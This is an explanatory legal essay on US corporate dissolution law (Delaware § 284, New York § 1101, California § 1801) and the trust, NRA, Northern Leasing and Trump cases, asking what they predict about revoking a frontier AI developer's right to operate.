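# Withdrawing a frontier AI developer's right to operate: what the US record of dissolving corporations predicts

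## Charters, licences and the ways a government can withdraw them

Judicial dissolution is a court order that ends a corporation's legal existence. In the form relevant here, a US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, asks for the order, arguing that the company has misused the powers the state gave it. People often call this the "corporate death penalty". Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a teaching text for law students, describes it as a rare remedy.

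Some proposals for governing AI would similarly let a government suspend or revoke a frontier developer's right to train or deploy its models. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The record of dissolution suits is some evidence of how governments would use such a power. But the corporate charter that a court revokes in a dissolution differs from permission to train or deploy AI models, and it's easy to draw the wrong lesson from the record without understanding that difference.

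### What a charter does

A corporation's charter is the grant of its legal existence. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, anyone can obtain one by filing a certificate of incorporation that gives the company's name, address, purpose and stock. The founders are a "body corporate" from the date of filing, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106. Commencement of corporate existence*. Legislatures once granted charters one at a time, often for a named purpose such as building a bridge. Today the grant is routine, and no official weighs whether the proposed business is a good idea.

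The charter makes the company a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The company lasts forever unless the certificate sets an end date. The charter also shields stockholders from the company's debts, unless the certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Investors can therefore put money into a risky company and stand to lose only that money.

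A charter does not license any particular activity. Founders can state the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity", so the same certificate could serve a bakery or an AI lab. A state that wants to control a line of business adds a separate requirement. For example, a company can get a Delaware charter to run a public utility, but to operate it inside Delaware, the company must also meet the requirements of Title 26 of the state's code. An operating authorisation is a licence or permit that a business needs in addition to its charter.

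According to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*, 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, many of which have their headquarters in another state. Anthropic and OpenAI are both chartered in Delaware but have offices in San Francisco.

### How a judicial dissolution runs

The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* sets out most of the procedure a large lab would face. The attorney general files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where a judge decides without a jury. The company can contest the complaint as it would any civil suit. Section 284, which covers revoking charters, sets no timetable.

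The state then has to prove its ground for revocation. Section 284 allows revocation for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises", where "franchises" has its old meaning of rights granted by the state. The section doesn't define abuse or misuse, so their meaning depends largely on how judges have read them. It qualifies only nonuse, for which the attorney general can't sue in a company's first two years.

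If the state wins, the court declares the charter forfeited. A court officer files the decree with the Secretary of State, who notes it on the company's certificate. Under § 278 the company remains a legal person for three years, or longer if the court directs, so that it can finish lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute the remainder. The court can put trustees or receivers in charge of this process, called winding up, and creditors are paid before stockholders.

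During the winding up, the company may not continue "the business for which the corporation was organized". Taken literally, that would stop a dissolved lab from selling access to its models as soon as the decree took effect. But the court can also make "just and equitable" orders about the company's affairs, and a judge could probably use that power to give customers time to move to another supplier.

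Dissolution looks weakest as a safety measure when the company's assets are sold. A lab's most valuable assets include its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its chips and its contracts for computing power. A buyer with its own charter could run the same models, perhaps with the same staff, and § 284 doesn't forbid this. The court has broad enough power over the assets that a judge might attach conditions to the sale, but the statute doesn't require any.

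A lab could also move its assets before judgment. Under § 271, a company can sell substantially everything it owns if its board approves and the holders of a majority of its voting stock agree at a meeting called on at least 20 days' notice. A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary normally needs no stockholder vote. A decree against the parent would leave the subsidiary's own charter in place, although the parent's shares in the subsidiary would be among the assets to sell. An attorney general who expected such a transfer could ask for an injunction, since § 283 lets the court issue one in proceedings of this type.

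Dissolution would still hurt the owners, who would lose control of the company and probably much of its value. The threat of that loss may influence a lab's behaviour even if its models would survive a sale.

### Grounds, plaintiffs and cures in three states

New York's grounds are longer than Delaware's. Section 1101 of its Business Corporation Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*, covers a corporation that:

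- obtained its charter by fraud or by concealing a material fact;
- exceeded its legal authority;
- broke a law that carries forfeiture of the charter as a consequence;
- did business "in a persistently fraudulent or illegal manner"; or
- abused its powers contrary to the state's public policy.

The word "persistently" could matter for AI because a single disaster, however large, doesn't obviously fit it. An attorney general would probably have to argue abuse of powers instead. Either side can insist on a jury. New York's law on nonprofit corporations has nearly identical grounds for dissolution.

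Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 1801*, California's attorney general can sue to dissolve a corporation that has "seriously offended against any provision of the statutes regulating corporations", fraudulently abused or usurped corporate powers, violated a law that makes the violation a ground for forfeiture, or failed to pay certain state taxes for five years. A lab that violated an AI safety law would not clearly fall under the first ground, because "statutes regulating corporations" most naturally means corporate law. But the California and New York lists both include violations that another law punishes with forfeiture. A legislature that wanted to make dissolution available against AI labs could therefore write that penalty into an AI statute without changing the corporate code.

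Under all three statutes, the attorney general decides whether to sue. In Justia's text of *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, a 1954 Delaware case, the Court of Chancery recalled an earlier forfeiture suit that had failed because the attorney general, the only proper complainant, had not signed the complaint. Delaware long gave private citizens a supporting role. The version of § 284 in Justia's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016) let the attorney general proceed "upon the relation of a proper party", which means in the state's name but at a private person's request. The current text omits those words. California's statute still mentions complaints from private parties, but they don't oblige the attorney general to sue.

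California's statute, unlike sections 284 and 1101, gives a company a chance to correct some faults before it is sued. If the company could correct the problem by amending its articles or taking other corporate action, the attorney general must give it written notice at least 30 days before suing, and can sue only if the company fails to start correcting the problem in that time or starts and doesn't follow through. A lab accused of lacking a safety procedure might avoid a suit by adopting one, but a lab whose model had already caused deaths would have nothing comparable to correct. Section 1801 also lets California's courts order "partial relief" instead of dissolution.

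These statutes mostly apply to a state's own corporations. Section 1801 covers only "domestic" corporations, meaning those with California charters, and New York's law generally uses "corporation" to mean one chartered in New York. California's attorney general therefore can't use § 1801 to dissolve Anthropic or OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco but chartered in Delaware. A separate provision, Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 1508*, covers out-of-state corporations and lists dissolution among its remedies, but it enforces duties such as those concerning shareholder meetings and company records. For most purposes, Delaware's attorney general is the official who could seek to dissolve either company.

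A suit of this type was traditionally called quo warranto, Latin for "by what warrant", because the state demands to know by what right a corporation uses its powers. Delaware still has a version for companies that defy a court. Under a section in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), if a corporation disobeys a final writ of mandamus (an order to perform a legal duty) for 30 days, a party to the case can report this to the attorney general, who must then sue. If the disobedience is proved, the court must forfeit the charter. Section 284 gives the attorney general and the court far more discretion.

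### Losing a charter without a trial

Companies can also lose their charters over unpaid taxes or missing paperwork, which is called administrative dissolution. Under the Delaware Code's franchise tax chapter, a corporation's charter becomes void if it goes a year without paying its annual tax or filing a complete annual report, and the governor issues a yearly proclamation repealing the charters of such companies. Anyone who keeps using a repealed charter risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company can usually undo the dissolution. *My Delaware Company Is 'Void'*, a guide from the company-filing firm IncNow, explains that a certificate of revival restores the company to good standing. A count of "revoked charters" that includes these cases is a very poor measure of how often states punish misconduct.

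The tax chapter also gives the attorney general a much faster power than § 284 does. Once a company's franchise tax is three months overdue, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, on five days' notice, for an injunction barring the company from doing any business in Delaware until it pays. Section 284 sets no comparable timetable for proceedings against a company that endangers the public.

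### Four acts that people confuse

Talk of "shutting down" an AI lab can refer to four different acts. Ending the corporation is the one described so far.

A state can also bar a company chartered elsewhere, known as a "foreign" corporation, from doing business within its borders. Section 109 of New York's Business Corporation Law lets the attorney general restrain a foreign corporation from using corporate rights in New York that state law has not granted it (Counsel Stack, *Actions or special proceedings by attorney-general*). The company still exists in its home state and can keep trading in other states. A lab whose data centres are outside New York would mainly lose its customers and offices there.

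Withdrawing an operating authorisation stops an activity but does not dissolve the corporation. A bank that loses its banking licence is still a corporation, with property and debts, but it can no longer operate as a bank. The regulator can suspend the authorisation and later lift the suspension, or revoke it permanently.

The narrowest act is an order to stop one product. A court or regulator might require a lab to take a single model offline, but the lab could still train the next one.

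| Act | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the corporation | All of that company's business, apart from winding up | Its assets, including model weights, which a buyer can use; subsidiaries with their own charters |
| Barring an out-of-state company | Its business in one state | The corporation, and its business everywhere else |
| Withdrawing an operating authorisation | The activity that needs the authorisation | The corporation, its assets and its other activities |
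| Ordering one product stopped | That product or model | The corporation, its other models and its research |

One official can pursue two of these at once. In a 1958 Delaware case, Chancellor Seitz of the Court of Chancery described a suit in which the attorney general sought to revoke the charter of the Fifth Ward Republican Club. The attorney general apparently also wanted an injunction to stop the club's officers from running it, on the ground that they were creating a public nuisance. Revoking the charter would not necessarily have closed the premises, since people can run a club without incorporating it. Likewise, revoking an AI developer's charter would not necessarily stop its model from being run. If the worry is that a particular model is dangerous, an order against whoever operates it addresses the danger more directly than revoking the charter.

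### There is no general AI licence to withdraw

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a general licence to train or deploy a frontier model, but some states regulate the companies that build them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

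Congress has not settled on any of the AI proposals before it. The best developed is probably the FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced with Democratic support in July. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) found the party's senators still debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Even mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI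 companies remains a proposal, which Senator Chris Van Hollen included in the plan described in Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

Existing laws, such as export controls, can restrict particular transactions or products, but AI labs hold no general licence to operate that a US government could revoke. To end a lab's right to operate, a state could try to revoke its corporate charter under statutes that were not written with AI in mind, or a legislature could create a new power.

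## What courts have required before dissolving a corporation

Courts deciding whether misconduct justifies dissolving a corporation usually start from an 1890 ruling in which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dissolved a sugar refining company. The judges required both a serious breach of the company's legal duties and actual or threatened injury to the public. The second requirement is the public-harm threshold.

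Under that ruling, the company must already have committed the breach, but the breach need not have harmed the public yet. Judges in Ohio and Illinois reasoned similarly over the next five years. A Delaware judge later described a narrower practice, in which courts look for sustained illegality.

### The sugar trust

In the 1880s, competing companies in several industries combined by forming "trusts". Stockholders in each company gave their shares to one board of trustees and received certificates that paid a portion of the combined profits. Each company kept its charter, but the trustees picked its directors and ran the companies as a group.

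Finch's 1890 opinion for a unanimous Court of Appeals in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* described how one refiner joined such a trust. North River's stockholders voted to join in April 1887, and the company's secretary signed the trust agreement in September. In early November the stockholders voted to withdraw. Three weeks later they agreed to sell all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, one of the trust's eleven trustees, and the shares ended up with the trust. Searles became the company's president and closed its refinery, which had been making at least 275,000 pounds of sugar a day. The idle company still earned a share of the profits from the trust's other refineries.

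The company argued that its stockholders had made the deal and that the corporation itself had done nothing. Finch thought that accepting this would leave the state powerless whenever a company misused its charter. He reasoned that when all the stockholders and officers act together, the company has acted, even without a board resolution. He also held it against the company that its directors recorded the transfer of shares to the trustees and let the trustees vote, when they could have refused to record it.

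Finch called dissolution "corporate death" and wrote that a court needs "clear and abundant reason" to order it. The state had to prove "some sin against the law of its being" by the company that "has produced or tends to produce injury to the public". A merely formal breach was not enough. If a company's misconduct affects only private parties, they can sue for themselves, and the state has no reason to step in.

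He then restated the test as two questions, whether the company had "exceeded or abused its powers" and whether that excess or abuse did "threaten or harm the public welfare". The first quotation follows another printing of the opinion, the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. North River Sugar Ref. Co.*

Under this test, the company must already have done wrong, but the harm can be something the wrong "tends to" produce. A court could therefore dissolve a company that had broken the law in a way likely to hurt the public, without waiting for the injury, but not one that only seemed likely to break the law.

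North River had wrongfully given up all control of its business, even the power to pay a dividend, so that "only the shell of the corporation was left standing". It had also joined what amounted to a partnership of twenty corporations, which New York law did not allow. The refiners could have merged under a state statute, but that would have produced a single corporation under the state's supervision, with stock limited to the fair value of the merged companies, about half the face value of the trust's certificates.

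### What harm New York proved

Finch considered illegality and public injury together, and he mostly inferred the injury. He reasoned that states grant charters for the public's benefit, so a company that gives up its independence defeats the purpose of its charter and to that extent harms the public. He considered the harm greater when many companies do the same and a body outside the state's control comes to dominate an industry.

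On Finch's reasoning, a state can hold a corporation to a stricter standard than a person who does the same thing. The company could point out that one very rich person might lawfully have bought every refinery and run them together. Finch answered that few individuals had that much money, and fewer would risk it all on one industry. Corporations make such combinations far easier, and because the state creates corporations, it would share responsibility for the result.

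The clearest harm already done was the loss of one refinery's output. Finch had no doubt that the trust closed the refinery to reduce the supply of sugar. But neither he nor the trial judge pointed to a rise in sugar prices or a customer who had paid more. Finch also expressly left open whether the trust was an unlawful monopoly.

In his 1889 ruling in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.*, the trial judge, Barrett, found that the trust included every sugar refinery in New York and all but five of the comparable ones in the country. Its trustees could therefore close refineries, restrict supply and raise prices at will. The company's lawyers replied that anyone with capital could build a new refinery. Barrett thought the trust could make a large profit at the public's expense before a competitor got started, and then cut prices to ruin the competitor.

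Barrett also addressed how much harm a state must prove. He quoted a legal treatise under which the state need not show actual injury if the act is "such as in the nature of things is calculated to produce injury". Another treatise he quoted is less favorable to the state because it refers to an unlawful act that "is an injury to the public", but Barrett treated the two as the same rule. He also cited an earlier Illinois case for the idea that every company accepts its charter on condition that it will not become "dangerous or hazardous to the safety of the State or community". That wording could cover dangers very different from monopoly, but Barrett did not have to apply it to any of them.

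In the end he asked whether the combination would "inevitably tend to public injury", a stricter test than whether it might cause some. He could conclude that it would because earlier judges had condemned similar agreements among canal boat owners, coal companies, salt producers and the grain dealers of a single town. In the salt case the judges had struck down the agreement without asking whether prices had risen unreasonably, because they knew what such agreements usually led to. A judge facing an unfamiliar danger would have no such history and would probably have to rely on experts' predictions.

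The New York rulings therefore support the reading that the harm can lie in the future. However, something had already gone wrong by the time the Court of Appeals ruled, since the refinery had stood idle for about two and a half years.

### What dissolving the refiner achieved

Finch did not discuss a lesser remedy. The court could perhaps have ordered North River to leave the trust, but the trust held the company's stock and had shut its only refinery, so little of the company was left to save. Finch had warned that corporations carry on much of the people's business and that courts should be slow to destroy them. North River no longer did any business, so the judges may have found it easier to dissolve than a company with many customers.

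The ruling did not stop the sugar industry from combining. By 1895 a single New Jersey corporation, the American Sugar Refining Company, controlled a large majority of US sugar refineries, according to Fuller's Supreme Court opinion that year in *United States v. E. C. Knight Co*. Finch's reasoning did little to prevent this, since he had objected to separate corporations acting as partners but accepted that companies could become one corporation where a statute allowed it.

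A company's most valuable rights can also outlast its charter. New York's legislature dissolved the Broadway Surface Railroad Company by statute in 1886. According to an editor's note printed with Barrett's opinion, the Court of Appeals held in *People v. O'Brien* that the company's permission to run a street railway survived because it was property, which neither the legislature nor a court could destroy by ending the charter.

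### Why Standard Oil of Ohio kept its charter

The Standard Oil trust was set up like the sugar trust. Minshall's 1892 opinion for the Ohio Supreme Court in *State v. Standard Oil Co* recorded that nine trustees held 34,993 of the Ohio company's 35,000 shares and its directors held the other seven. The company's written answer left enough of this undisputed for the court to decide the case on the pleadings, the two sides' formal statements of their positions.

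Standard Oil's breach resembled North River's. Ohio law required directors to run a company for its own stockholders and for the purposes in its charter. The trustees, whose main office was in New York, were instead running Standard Oil for everyone who held a trust certificate.

Minshall went further than Finch on public injury, condemning the trust as an attempt at a "virtual monopoly". He allowed that the trust might have made petroleum products better and cheaper, as its defenders said, but thought the law should judge monopolies by what they usually do. He quoted a Michigan judge who had said of the match industry that a company may cut prices to crush its competitors and can raise them whenever it likes. He also counted the loss of independent livelihoods as a harm, because he thought a republic was better off with many people in business for themselves. On this view, a state can meet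 the public-harm threshold even if consumers have gained so far.

The company nevertheless kept its charter, because the state had sued too late. An Ohio statute required any action to forfeit a charter to begin within five years of the act complained of. The trust agreement had reached its final form in January 1882, and the state said it had learned of the agreement only in late 1889. The state's lawyers argued that the limit applied only to suits by local prosecutors, not to those by the attorney general, and that the five-year period could not run while the state was unaware of the agreement. Minshall rejected both arguments because the statute made no exception for the attorney general and allowed for late discovery only in fraud suits, and this was not a fraud suit.

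A different time limit, twenty years, applied to suits over a company's use of a particular power. The court could therefore still forbid the company to make or perform the trust agreement, and it did. Minshall wrote that the company would disobey the order if it recognised the trustees' shares, paid the trustees dividends or let them vote.

So the court's reason for choosing the lesser remedy was not that it was fairer or likely to work better, and there is some evidence that it worked poorly. In *The Breaking Up of the Trust* (The Observatory), a chapter of her history of Standard Oil, the journalist Ida Tarbell called what followed "an apparent dissolution" of the trust.

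The time limit also rewarded secrecy, because under Minshall's ruling a company that hid a breach for five years would keep its charter unless the state could show that the fraud exception applied. Hiding a trust agreement was not unusual. Barrett noted that the sugar trust's agreement forbade showing it to anyone without the board's express permission.

### The Illinois whiskey trust

In Illinois, the attorney general sued a company that was itself the combination. The Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in *The Distilling and Cattle Feeding Company v. The People* (Bailey, 1895) gives the state's account of how the company came about. The whiskey trust formed in May 1887 and absorbed 81 distilling companies within a year. In 1890 its trustees turned it into an Illinois corporation, which took over the distilleries' property.

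The state alleged that this corporation controlled 95% of US production of spirits and alcohol and dictated prices. It had bought distilleries to dismantle them. When it bought two Chicago competitors, it made their main owners promise not to distil within a thousand miles of the city for five years. It also offered buyers a rebate of seven cents a gallon, payable after six months if they had bought only from its approved dealers during that time.

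The company countered that it had never produced more than 65% of the spirits the market needed, that eighteen competitors could supply two-thirds of demand, and that average prices had been lower since its creation than in the ten years before.

The company's lawyers had mixed denials with justifications in ways that Illinois procedure did not allow. They amended their pleas twice, then chose to stand by them despite their defects. That left the state's allegations without a valid answer, so no court decided whether they were true. Bailey had to decide only whether they were enough to take away the company's corporate rights.

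Bailey held that they were. A charter to run a distilling business did not give the company power to take over the whole industry, and turning an illegal trust into a corporation did not make it legal. The company denied that it had meant to create a monopoly, but Bailey considered its motives "of little materiality" if it had used powers the law did not give it. He inferred the public harm from the trust's design, which he thought made sense only as a plan to control output and prices.

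The court upheld the order stripping the company of its corporate rights, eight years after the trust began. A newspaper report from 1895, *Death of the Trust*, put the time for winding up at two years. The company already had a receiver, who was suing Joseph Greenhut, one of the trust's original trustees, for an account of the money.

Ohio's lesser remedy would have been hard to apply here. Standard Oil of Ohio could in principle leave its trust and carry on as an oil company, but the whiskey company owned the combined distilleries outright and had no separate business to return to. To break up the combination without dissolving the company, a court would have had to order it to sell distilleries and then supervise the sales.

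Bailey noted that Nebraska's courts had already acted against one member of the same whiskey trust for exceeding its corporate powers (acting *ultra vires*). He thought New York's Court of Appeals had rested its North River decision solely on the same ground, which would mean that the public-harm requirement had almost no effect on the outcome. Finch's words don't support this reading, since he required the state to show both a breach and an injury. But Bailey was nearly right about how Finch applied the test, because Finch needed very little separate proof of harm once he had found a serious breach.

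### Delaware's narrower approach

Delaware's opinions matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are chartered there. In a 1954 case about school segregation, Vice Chancellor Marvel of the Court of Chancery quoted Finch's two questions and then described a more cautious practice. He wrote that judges, perhaps reluctant to decide for themselves which unauthorised acts hurt the public, generally look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law" (opinion text from Justia).

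On this account, the legislature has a larger role in deciding what counts as harm. Finch could infer public injury from the nature of the company's wrong, but the judges Marvel described would rather find that the company has repeatedly done something the law already forbids. An attorney general would have an easier time before such a judge with clear violations of a statute, and would struggle with only a novel theory of danger.

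Marvel's examples suggest what "sustained" means. In *Southerland v. Decimo Club* (1928), the Court of Chancery ordered forfeiture against a club that had organised as a nonprofit although profit was a conspicuous aim. The judge was convinced that the club had done this to get around Delaware's corporation and revenue laws. An Indiana hotel company lost its charter for running a gambling house. In both cases the illegality was part of how the company operated, so the state did not need to count separate offences. The same was true of the trusts, whose agreements were continuing arrangements, and none of these companies lost its charter over a single event.

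The defendant in Marvel's own case was the National Association for the Advancement of White People, a nonprofit that opposed racial integration. Milford High School in Delaware had closed in September 1954 after protests against its admission of eleven Black students. The association held meetings and urged a boycott, and only about a third of the school's students attended when it reopened. The attorney general sued to revoke the association's charter and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped all its activities until the court decided the case.

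Marvel found that the association had exceeded its charter powers and had actively helped bring about violations of the school attendance law, but he refused the injunction. It would have shut the association down as completely as a final judgment, and he thought granting it would mean concluding, before any trial, that the association had no real defence. He also saw no threat of irreparable injury serious enough to justify an immediate order, because the boycott had achieved its aim and, in his view, no longer threatened attendance.

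Under Finch's test, a state can rely on either past or future harm at final judgment. Delaware's attorney general wanted a quick order, for which only future harm counted. The court ruled just six weeks after the association's first meeting in the state, but the state had to meet a stricter standard to get a remedy at that stage.

The opinion is weaker authority than its wording suggests. Marvel's remark about sustained illegality describes what other courts generally do, and he was ruling on preliminary motions. The case also involved political speech, and he wrote that the court should hesitate to judge "controversial words and actions". A judge might hesitate less over a company whose product endangered lives. Marvel also refused to dismiss the suit, so the state could still seek revocation at trial.

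All three Delaware defendants, including the Fifth Ward Republican Club in Seitz's 1958 case, were clubs or associations. Their cases are a poor guide to how the Court of Chancery would treat a company with billions of dollars in assets and customers who depend on it.

### Suits that leave no opinion

Court opinions are good evidence of the test judges say they apply but poor evidence of how often companies meet it, because an attorney general who decides not to sue, or who drops a suit, usually leaves no opinion behind. The Standard Oil case could have ended that way. Tarbell recounts, in the chapter published by The Observatory, that the businessman Marcus Hanna and others tried to persuade Ohio's attorney general not to press the case. He persisted, but court opinions don't show how many other attorneys general gave in to similar pressure.

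The suits that did go ahead also had facts that unusually favored the states, which won judgments against all three trust companies. Each breach lay in a written agreement that the company could not plausibly explain away, and no court had to settle a serious factual dispute about harm. In New York both sides asked the judge to direct a verdict, Ohio's judges worked from the pleadings, and the Illinois company forfeited its chance to contest the 95% figure. The opinions therefore offer almost no guidance on how a judge would rule if a company admitted the breach but brought its own experts to deny that the public was in danger.

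## Dissolution suits and petitions since the 1990s

In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights group. The judge dismissed the dissolution claims before trial, even though he had to assume at that stage that her factual allegations were true. Unlike the trust cases, which the states won, her suit shows what kind of serious misconduct falls short of the public-harm threshold.

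### The National Rifle Association

The NRA is based in Virginia, but New York chartered it in 1871, so New York's attorney general, Letitia James, could seek to dissolve it. She began investigating in April 2019, according to The Trace (2024), a newsroom that covers gun violence. In August 2020 she sued the group and four current or former officers.

Justice Joel Cohen of the state's trial court summarised her allegations in *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association* (FindLaw). She alleged that Wayne LaPierre, who had run the group since the early 1990s, had it spend more than $1 million in four years on private flights he was not on. She also alleged that he secured a contract that would pay him more after he left than he earned in the job, and that board members who raised concerns about the group's finances lost their committee seats.

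The NRA tried to leave New York by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021, while announcing that it was in its best financial condition in years. LaPierre said that "dumping New York" was an important part of the plan. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing that May after a twelve-day trial, finding that the NRA had filed to gain an advantage in James's suit and to avoid regulation.

Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022. New York's nonprofit law makes the public's interest paramount when an attorney general seeks dissolution. Cohen read it together with the 1890 sugar trust ruling and a 1994 decision that required "grave, substantial and continuing abuse, involving a public rather than a private right". James alleged harm mainly to the NRA, its members and its donors. Cohen considered this harm mostly private and found that James's other claims could remedy it by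 making the officers repay the money and removing them from their posts.

James argued that the law entitled her to seek dissolution of any charity that had broken the law. Cohen agreed that she could ask for it but refused to apply a "hair-trigger standard" when deciding whether to grant it. He pointed out that she had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the NRA, that the group existed mainly to carry it out, or that the group could not do its legitimate work after the accused officers left.

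Cohen's examples of public harm mostly involve outsiders. One company advertised floor-waxing jobs in order to sell overpriced waxing machines to applicants. A school company covered cash shortages with refunds it owed former students. He also mentioned a corporation that served as a front for a paedophile organisation.

An AI company looted by its executives would probably be treated as the NRA was. A company that skipped safety tests to release a model sooner would be easier to dissolve if the model then injured strangers, because the company would have gained from misconduct that harmed outsiders. It could still argue that replacing the executives responsible would be enough.

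Cohen also considered the speech and association rights of the NRA's millions of members, which dissolution might restrict indirectly. He acknowledged that the state was not regulating speech, and said these rights would not prevent dissolution if it was clearly warranted. But free-speech cases led him to prefer narrow remedies, and he wrote that dissolution should be "the last option, not the first". An AI developer has no comparable membership, but it could still ask a court to try narrower remedies first.

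James's main claims against the NRA and its officers went to trial in January 2024. LaPierre resigned just before the trial began, and in February the jury found him and the NRA liable. ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant, says judgment* reports that LaPierre was liable for $5.4 million and had already repaid more than $1 million of it.

Cohen decided the other remedies himself after a second trial in July. According to Courthouse News Service, he refused to appoint a monitor over the NRA's finances and barred LaPierre from working for the group for ten years, though the state had sought a lifetime ban. In the final judgment that December, he ordered 13 governance reforms and refused seven others, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The NRA had to change its board elections, hire an outside compliance consultant, and remove from its audit committee anyone who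 had served on it between 2014 and 2022.

The NRA paid no fine. Rocky Marshall, a board member who wanted to overhaul the group, told The Trace that the order was "very minimal". LaPierre appealed, but in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the repayment order and his ten-year ban from serving as an NRA officer or director (Insurance Journal, 2026). The court also rejected his argument that the ban violated his free-speech rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-NRA CEO LaPierre Unable to Escape $4 Million Repayment Order* (2026).

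James lost on dissolution nineteen months after filing the complaint, and reaching final judgment took more than four years. But The Trace reports that the NRA's membership and revenue collapsed after journalists and investigators exposed the misconduct in 2019.

### Northern Leasing

Cohen cited one recent case in which New York had won a dissolution order against an operating business, Northern Leasing Systems, which financed leases of credit card machines for small shops. The state sued it and several related companies in April 2016 over conduct going back to 2010.

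Webber (2021), writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Matter of People v Northern Leasing Sys., Inc*, described the scheme. Independent salespeople signed up owners of businesses such as flower shops and hair salons, many of whom did not realise they were agreeing to a lease. The owners could not cancel, and they paid far more in total than the machines were worth, which was typically a few hundred dollars. If they stopped paying, the companies sued them in New York City, although more than 95% of those sued lived outside New York State. The companies won more than 19,000 judgments by default.

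The trial judge, Lucy Billings, ordered Northern Leasing's dissolution in May 2020 without a trial. The state had submitted sworn statements from 873 customers and guarantors. In her opinion, published on FindLaw as *People of the State of New York v. Northern Leasing Systems, Inc*, she rejected the companies' argument that these people were a tiny share of their customers. She considered the number of satisfied customers irrelevant to whether the companies had committed fraud.

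The companies also argued that the complaints were ordinary business disputes and did not show a menace to the public. Billings replied that her finding of persistent fraud "necessarily" defeated that argument, so the state did not need to prove public harm separately. Her approach is hard to reconcile with Cohen's insistence that breaking the law is not enough to justify dissolution. The results most likely differed because Northern Leasing's victims were outsiders and the fraud was part of how it made money.

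An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users could not count on their satisfaction to prevent its dissolution if a state proved persistent fraud against a few thousand people. But the state would have to prove that the illegal conduct was persistent, and Northern Leasing had already faced one enforcement action. In 2012 New York accused the same group of companies of taking unauthorised fees from the bank accounts of nearly 110,000 former customers, and a 2013 court order forbade further deception.

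Billings barred the companies from the leasing business, cancelled leases going back to 2013, threw out the default judgments and ordered restitution. Only after all this was done did Northern Leasing have to dissolve, within 60 days. A judge was still working out restitution in 2023, according to a later ruling published by the New York State courts. The ban on leasing protected new customers, and it did not depend on the restitution.

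Even so, Northern Leasing's business reappeared under other names. In *Matter of People v Leasing Expenses Co. LLC* (2021), the Appellate Division, First Department, recounted how the company's founders used family trusts to set up two new companies while the first suit was in progress. After the dissolution order, two Northern Leasing executives resigned to run the new companies. These used nearly identical leases and overlapped with Northern Leasing in owners, office space and phone numbers.

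New York's second suit went much faster. A judge issued a temporary restraining order in December 2020 and a permanent injunction three months later. The state sued under a law against persistent business fraud, Executive Law § 63(12), instead of asking the judge to revoke a charter. That law lets the attorney general seek an injunction on five days' notice. It requires the state to show that conduct had a "capacity or tendency to deceive", which is easier than proving grave public harm. The state had also just proved the same scheme against Northern Leasing, which must have saved considerable time.

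### The Trump Organization

James relied on § 63(12) again in September 2022, when she sued Donald Trump, his company and several of its executives. She alleged that they had inflated the value of his assets in financial statements to banks and insurers. Trump's lawyers responded that the lenders had been happy with the loans and had been repaid.

Justice Arthur Engoron, who had also heard the second leasing suit, found fraud in September 2023, before trial. According to a New York State Bar Association case digest (2025), he ordered the cancellation of certificates that Trump's companies had filed under General Business Law § 130. He also told the parties to recommend receivers to "manage the dissolution".

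It was unclear how far Engoron's order would shut the companies down. New York businesses file § 130 certificates to trade under a name other than their own, and losing one would not ordinarily end a company's existence. The order also mentioned receivers and dissolution, which suggested that Engoron meant to do more, but he had not explained what would happen to the companies' buildings, tenants or staff. An appeals court put the cancellation of the certificates on hold and let the trial go ahead.

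Engoron withdrew the cancellation in his final decision in February 2024, relying instead on an independent monitor and a new compliance director to supervise the company. He also ordered the defendants to pay $489 million, including interest, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. He barred Trump from running a New York company for three years and his two eldest sons for two.

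The appeals court threw out the financial penalty in August 2025 but upheld the temporary leadership bans (Sisak, 2025). *Appeals court throws out Trump's $454 million civil fraud judgment* (Katersky, Charalambous and Portnoy, 2025) reports that all five judges thought the penalty should be thrown out but disagreed about almost everything else. Two considered Trump properly liable for fraud, two wanted a retrial, and the fifth would have dismissed the case. The two who favoured a retrial joined the result only so that the parties could appeal to the state's highest court (New York Appellate Digest, 2025).

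That appeal was still before the Court of Appeals in November 2026, when 17 other attorneys general urged the court to reject Trump's arguments (Simpson 2026, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*). In his August filing, Trump called the penalty unconstitutional and disputed James's authority to bring the case (Briceno 2026, *Trump's lawyers put Dem AG on notice for targeting his family*). The company is still operating more than four years after the suit began.

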